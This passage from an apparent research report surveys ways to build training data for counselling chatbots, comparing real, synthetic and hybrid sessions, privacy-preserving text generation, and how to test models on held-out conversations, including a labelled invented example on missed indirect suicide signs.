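Models can learn little about this from current synthetic clients. MAGneT gives each client one of three fixed attitudes, and in Gong's comparison the supporter's strategy was far less informative about the client's next mood in GPT-4o's dialogues than in human ones. Chatbots have similar trouble. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a GPT-4o chatbot that helps people plan rewarding activities. It completed every phase of the treatment in 48 sessions with simulated users, and experts rated it 4.03 out of 6 on average. But in one of its two worst sessions, the user kept doubting that the treatment would help, and the chatbot answered each doubt and struggled to return to the task. It also often accepted users' plans without asking whether they were realistic.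 Training on real sessions might help with these problems, but the study doesn't show that it would, because the chatbot's developers had not trained it on either kind of dialogue.

Jacobson's team has tried to write training data that teaches Therabot to ask questions leading people to test their own beliefs. People tend to become defensive when someone tells them they are wrong. A manual can explain that principle well, but it is less useful for showing the many ways a client can avoid the question.

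### Why real sessions could still mislead

The pace of real therapy can be wrong for a chatbot. A psychologist may spend three to six hours assessing a new patient before starting treatment. Jacobson's team found that Therabot's users wouldn't accept this and wanted something useful early on, so a model that copied real first sessions would drive people away. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with no connection to the project, told Valley News that he teaches trainees to listen for what patients are thinking as well as what they say. His replies in a session would depend partly on his guesses about those thoughts, which no transcript records.

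Recorded sessions also contain ordinary and poor therapy. Keeping only the sessions of clients who got better would not reliably remove it, because people often improve without treatment, as the Therabot waiting list shows. This filter would favour therapists whose clients happened to be recovering as well as skilled therapists, and it could discard excellent sessions with very ill clients.

Dartmouth now has real chatbot conversations from the Therabot trial, linked to participants' symptom scores. Heinz told Valley News that the team has never used them for training, which would require every participant's consent and careful de-identification. Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list, although its developers had fine-tuned it on dialogues with invented clients. A new project can therefore build something useful without real sessions, though it may need them to find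 out how its chatbot handles a client who doesn't cooperate.

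## Ways of combining the two sources

A team that has both kinds of data can train on both. Zhezherau and Yanockin (2024), in *Hybrid Training Approaches for LLMs*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini. They transcribed more than 300 therapy sessions from a video site and added synthetic ones to reach 500. On a 10-point scale for relevance, fine-tuning on the transcripts alone lowered the model's average score from 8.08 to 7.24, while fine-tuning on the mixture raised it to 8.66. This fits the Therabot team's bad experience with therapy videos. But the transcribed sessions, though described as real, were role-plays, the mixture was larger, and models played the patients and gave the scores. As with Google's AMIE, nobody tested the synthetic sessions alone.

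Other methods combine the two sources within a single conversation. They keep the most useful or least private part of a real record and replace the rest.

| Method | Who writes the user side | Who writes the reply side |
|---|---|---|
| New replies to logged messages | Real people | Clinicians |
| Private artificial messages | A model trained on real messages | A model or an expert |
| Regenerated clients | A model | Real counsellors, with a model's edits |
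| Dialogues from case reports | A model, from a counsellor's report | A model, from the same report |
| Sessions planned from role-plays | A model, following counsellors' patterns | A model, following counsellors' patterns |
| Practice with simulated patients | A model | The model in training, which a judge scores on clinical criteria |

### New expert replies to real messages

A developer can cut off a logged conversation at an important message and have a clinician write the next reply. The model then learns how a professional would respond to what a real person wrote, as in the conversation where the user pastes a resignation letter and mentions lithium six messages later. By the earlier estimate, this costs only slightly more than having experts invent the whole dialogue.

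OpenAI may have used this method in its 2025 update, but it has published nothing that isolates the method's effect. The closest measured result comes from Liu and colleagues, who had success with GPT-4o-mini's replies to logged messages. Their result doesn't show what clinicians' replies would add.

The clinicians also have to read the messages, which exposes users' private information. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) examined about 12,000 public messages from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The publishers had tried to remove every conversation with identifying details, but the team still found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text. One user had pasted in a medical report and asked for the date and the provider's name.

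### Artificial messages with a privacy guarantee

Yu's team proposed giving reviewers artificial messages instead. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 180,000 real messages under differential privacy, which limits how much any one message can affect the result, and used it to generate a million artificial ones. The mix of subjects didn't match the real messages closely enough, so the team sorted the artificial messages into 1,000 groups, counted how many real messages were closest to each group, added random noise to the counts, and kept artificial messages in proportion to the noisy counts.

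To test the result, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered both real and artificial messages, and a small model was fine-tuned on each set. GPT-4 then compared the models' replies with those of a model trained on public language exercises. The model trained on real messages won 68.9% of comparisons, and the one trained on artificial messages 67.8%. Without the step that matched the mix of subjects, the model trained on artificial messages won 62.7%.

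In general chat, that loses almost nothing. But the noise in the counts had a standard deviation of 10, and the average group contained 180 real messages. Noise of that size would barely change a group of 1,800 but could triple a group of five or erase it, and crises are more likely to be in the small groups. The guarantee also covers each message rather than each person.

Later work has found larger losses in medicine. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), models that assign diagnostic codes to hospital records scored only about 0.22 out of 1 when trained on private synthetic records, and did badly even on common diagnoses. In *SynBench* (2025), a classifier scored 74.0 on a biomedical test when trained on the original texts, but 30.6 when trained on text from one of the better private methods. Some of the loss comes from generating synthetic text, since training on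 text from another method gave a score of only 53.0 even without privacy noise.

Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, generate text separately for each topic, which preserves more detail. They find that text from small groups is still often poor, because the privacy method makes word choice nearly random.

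A newer method, described in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), generates text without collecting raw messages. Each user's device converts a text into an embedding, two separate servers find regions where many embeddings lie close together, and a model turns noisy averages of those regions back into text. The results were about as useful as those of the best method that needs all the texts in one place. To protect people with unusual messages, the method avoids generating anything similar to a text with few neighbours, so experts have to write the rare cases.

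### Real counsellors with regenerated clients

Most of the private information in a counselling session is in the client's messages, and much of the skill is in the counsellor's. In *PsyDial*, Qiu and Lan (2025) therefore kept the counsellor's side of 2,382 real text sessions from a Chinese platform and replaced the client's. Two expert counsellors first changed names and ages in the counsellors' messages. A program then searched 5,016 public posts from people asking for help, found those most similar to what the client had written, and deleted the client's messages. GPT-4o wrote new client messages to fit the counsellor's existing ones, using a post as the new client's problem. Finally, a model edited the counsellor's messages so that the conversation flowed. Experts compared 500 of the new sessions with the originals and found no remaining private content.

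Qiu and Lan fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the different versions of the data and had a GPT model compare their replies on 101 dialogues from counselling books. The copy trained on the real sessions beat the copies trained on regenerated clients and unedited counsellors in about 62% of comparisons, but lost to the copy trained on the edited version in 59.5%.

Replacing the clients therefore made the data worse, and the gain came from having a model edit the counsellors' messages. The editing also lengthened those messages from 24 to 31 characters on average. Qiu and Lan warn that model judges tend to favour long replies, so length may explain part of the gain. Still, PsyDial keeps more of the counsellors' wording than Psych8k, in which GPT-4 rewrote both sides.

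The new clients are the main weakness. In about the same amount of text, they used 21,723 different words, while the real clients used 41,231. GPT-4o also saw the counsellor's next message before it wrote the client's, so it could easily make the client say exactly what fits the reply. *CounselTraj* finds that PsyDial's clients resemble fully synthetic ones, who tell most of their story at the start. Clients in sessions between people begin with short messages and open up later.

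### Dialogues from case reports

Many counsellors write a report instead of keeping a transcript. For *CPsyCoun*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 4,700 anonymised reports from two Chinese counselling websites and selected 3,134 that each described one case completely. The language model GLM-4 played a supervisor and turned each report into a note with a treatment plan. It then played a counsellor and wrote a dialogue from the report and the note. The dialogues average 8.7 turns.

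GPT-4 rated dialogues made this way 3.44 for professionalism, compared with 2.25 for dialogues that GLM-4 wrote straight from the reports. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on them raised its professionalism score from 2.16 to 2.65, compared with 2.36 for GLM-4 itself. The test used 45 synthetic dialogues. Every model received full marks for safety, so the test couldn't show which was safer.

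A report contains what the counsellor remembered and thought worth recording. In one, about a 24-year-old woman with social phobia, the counsellor recalls using hypnotherapy and analysis to help her find the root of the problem. The report didn't include what they said to each other, so GLM-4 generated all of the dialogue. Such reports are probably a better source of situations than of replies, and a team could give them to experts who need ideas.

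### Sessions planned from role-plays

Role-plays preserve the rhythm of a session, even though the client is acting. *CounselTraj* (November 2026) learns this rhythm from the role-plays in KokoroChat and uses it to lengthen short synthetic dialogues in Chinese.

The team chose 1,006 KokoroChat sessions with high client ratings. Gemini labelled each message by its function, such as an open question from the counsellor or hesitation from the client, and condensed each session into a short dialogue. The team then trained a small model to predict the full session's sequence of labels from the short dialogue. Given a new short dialogue, this model predicts a sequence that might include a short answer, a reflection, a hesitation and an open question, and another model writes a full session that follows it. This method produced 10,964 sessions of about 87 messages each.

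Model judges scored samples from 0 to 5. The short originals averaged 2.36, and versions that a model was asked to lengthen without a plan averaged 2.43. Versions that followed a plan made for a different conversation averaged 3.41, and those that followed the right plan averaged 4.24. More than half of the improvement over simple lengthening therefore came from following any plan, even the wrong one. Three psychology students preferred the planned sessions to the originals in over 70% of comparisons. When the planned sessions were compared with dialogues from professional books, the students preferred the planned sessions in 28% of comparisons and the book dialogues in 46%.

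The remaining weakness is that a model still has to invent the dialogue within each step. For example, the planner can schedule a moment when the client resists, but it doesn't supply what the client would say.

The team also fine-tuned a model on these sessions and compared it with nine others on PsyDial's book dialogues. Their model scored highest, but two of the others scored much lower than they had on the same dialogues in 2025. GPT-4o had then rated the CPsyCoun model 3.49 out of 5, close to the PsyDial model's 3.55. In the new test, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the CPsyCoun model 1.68, the lowest score of the ten, and the PsyDial model 2.59. The two teams may have run the models differently, but a result that can change this much is weak evidence about which training data is better.

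### Practice with simulated patients

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had experts rate conversations instead of writing replies, and used the ratings as the standard for checking a model judge. Two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy rated 116 conversations between models on 11 skills from a scale that supervisors use for human therapists, and marked four kinds of safety failure. The judge's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.56, about the same as the experts' ratings did with each other (0.58). The team dropped two skills on which the experts agreed too little.

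The model in training then talked to simulated patients, drawn from 13,093 profiles, for ten messages at a time. After each conversation it received the reward

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i}{6} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{4}\lambda_j v_j$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the score from 0 to 6 for a skill, *v*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the model committed a safety failure and 0 otherwise, and *w*<sub>i</sub> and *λ*<sub>j</sub> are weights. With equal skill weights that add up to 1 and a penalty of 0.5 for each failure, a conversation that scored 3 on every skill would earn 0.5, or nothing if the model also missed a crisis. The model had four conversations with each patient, and training made the replies in the better ones more likely.

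Clinicians who didn't know which version they were rating scored the 4-billion-parameter model at 0.10 out of 1 before training and 0.60 after it, which equals 3.6 on the original scale, where 3 is satisfactory. The average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Failures to address a crisis fell from 0.5 to 0.2, but failures to address abuse stayed at 0.2. The judge's figure for failures after training was 0.13 with the safety penalty and 0.43 without it, so training can improve a model's skill without making it safer.

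The judge was too lenient on safety, scoring the final model 0.13 while clinicians scored it 0.20. It also gave o3-mini, which was only prompted, a higher skill score (0.65) than the trained model (0.59), so the method may matter most for small models. All the patients were simulated, so it is unknown how the model would respond to real ones.

### Write, test, find the gaps and write again

The TherapyGym model practises on its own conversations, but no expert shows it a better reply. A team can add expert replies through a repeating cycle. Experts write a first set of dialogues, and the team fine-tunes a model on them and has clinicians test it. After a cautious release, the team looks for failures in conversations that users have agreed to share. If few users agree, the team can count how many conversations of each type there are inside the secure system and give the experts only the totals.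 The experts then write dialogues to fill the gaps, and the team retrains the model.

This reduces the build-up of errors described earlier because the experts now respond to conversations the model produced, including its mistakes, as Ross and colleagues recommended. One round isn't enough because the retrained model will make different mistakes.

### An invented example

Suppose a counselling chatbot responds well when people write that they want to die but misses indirect signs that they do. The numbers that follow are invented.

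The service asks users to donate difficult conversations a few days after they happen, and 4,000 people donate one each. Before anyone reads the conversations, the team randomly assigns half to a working set and sets the rest aside for testing. Clinicians read the whole working set and find 118 conversations with open suicidal statements and 82 with only indirect signs. The model responded acceptably in 112 of the conversations with open statements (95%) but only 34 of those with indirect signs (41%).

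In the 48 indirect cases the model missed, 19 people were giving away pets or possessions, 13 were putting passwords and bills in order for someone else, 10 called themselves a burden, and 6 were saying goodbye. The experts write 30 dialogues of each kind. They also write 60 similar but harmless ones, such as a user rehoming a dog because of an allergy, so that the model doesn't start asking everyone about suicide. At $300 each, these 180 dialogues cost $54,000. For each of the 48 failures, the experts also write the reply the model should have given at the first sign and another that recovers after the mistake.

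The team retrains the model, opens the locked set, and has both versions reply at the same points in the same conversations.

| Invented test results | Conversations | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reply to open statements | 120 | 114 (95%) | 113 (94%) |
| Acceptable reply to indirect signs | 80 | 32 (40%) | 56 (70%) |
| Needless question about suicide in harmless look-alikes | 200 | 4 (2%) | 14 (7%) |

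Of the 80 indirect cases, 28 improved and 4 got worse. By chance alone, the two numbers would be about equal. The true success rate could still be from about 59% to 79%. The new model also asks more needless questions, and clinicians have to decide whether that is acceptable. It probably is if the questions are gentle, because the alternative is missing someone at risk.

### What the held-out set needs

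None of the four counselling projects above reports a test on a held-out set (conversations not used for training) of new messages from a real service. They tested on book dialogues, synthetic dialogues or simulated clients, and the books may have been in the base models' pre-training data.

The team should divide the data by person, because two conversations with the same user can share a story and a way of writing. It should also include some conversations that took place after the training data ends. The team shouldn't rely on a classifier alone to choose the cases, since it may miss the same indirect messages that the model misses. In the example, clinicians read every donated conversation. The team should also compare the mix of cases with counts from the whole service.

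Each important kind of case needs enough examples to be measured separately. If the set had only 10 indirect cases instead of 80, and the model handled 7 of them well, its true success rate could be from about 40% to 90%. An average over all 2,000 conversations would mostly hide poor performance on the indirect cases, because they make up only 4% of the set.

At least two clinicians who didn't write the training dialogues should judge each reply without knowing which model produced it. They should answer a narrow question, such as whether the reply responded to the risk, and the team should report how often they agreed.

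The locked set also becomes less reliable the more often a team uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose the team tries ten versions that would all succeed in 70% of indirect cases in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 78% on these 80 conversations by luck. The team should therefore use the working set to compare versions and the locked set only for the final choice. If the experts write new dialogues from the 24 indirect cases that the new model still missed, the team should stop using those conversations for testing.

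Even a good held-out set can test only single replies. The users in it were answering the old model, so their later messages don't show how they would have reacted to the new one. If the new model asks about suicide and the user writes "why would you think that?", no stored conversation shows whether the model handles the next ten messages well. The team can test such exchanges with role-players before release, but it also needs newly donated conversations with the new model.
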